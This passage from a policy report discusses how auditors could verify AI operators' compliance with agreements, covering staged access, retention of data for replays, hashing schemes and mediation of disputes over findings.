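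5. **Impose a partial penalty.** This would discourage an operator from committing many small violations and keeping each one ambiguous.

An agreement should set out these steps in advance, including who can authorise each one. Otherwise, an auditor could demand the code on a weak suspicion, and an operator could argue about every request until the run ended. With these steps, access can start with a yes or no answer and widen only when the evidence justifies it.

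### Keeping the data

Auditors can investigate later only if the operator still has the data. The data needed for replays can include users' prompts, medical records or classified documents, and some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it with a large model.

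They suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. Small customers could be exempt, provided the auditor checked a sample of them to confirm that they were small. The operator could encrypt the data, keep it in the customer's own country and delete it after a few days if no discrepancy appeared. The auditor could also choose hashes at random soon after the work was done, so the operator would have to keep only the matching data.

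Deleting logs quickly conflicts with any plan to open them after an incident or rescan them with a better classifier. One compromise would be to keep hashes and totals for years but the original data for only days or weeks, extended automatically once a dispute begins. Auditors could not run a replay from a hash alone, so violations discovered late would be harder to prove.

### The right to contest a finding

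An operator facing a penalty needs a chance to show that the auditor is wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors in a report before the auditor publishes it, but not to influence its conclusions. Independent mediators would quickly settle disputes about what the auditor may see. If a company still refused access without a good reason, the auditor could draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

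The operator should receive its own copy of every signed reading so that it can look for a faulty meter or a mistake in the arithmetic. If it failed a test, it would also need to know which one, which may conflict with the auditor's wish to keep some tests secret. A mediator could examine the secret test and rule on it without showing it to the operator.

Two rival states might struggle to find a mediator they both trust. Baker and colleagues expect operators to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but a new international body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence agencies that a major state has. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office hire citizens of other countries to conduct its interviews.
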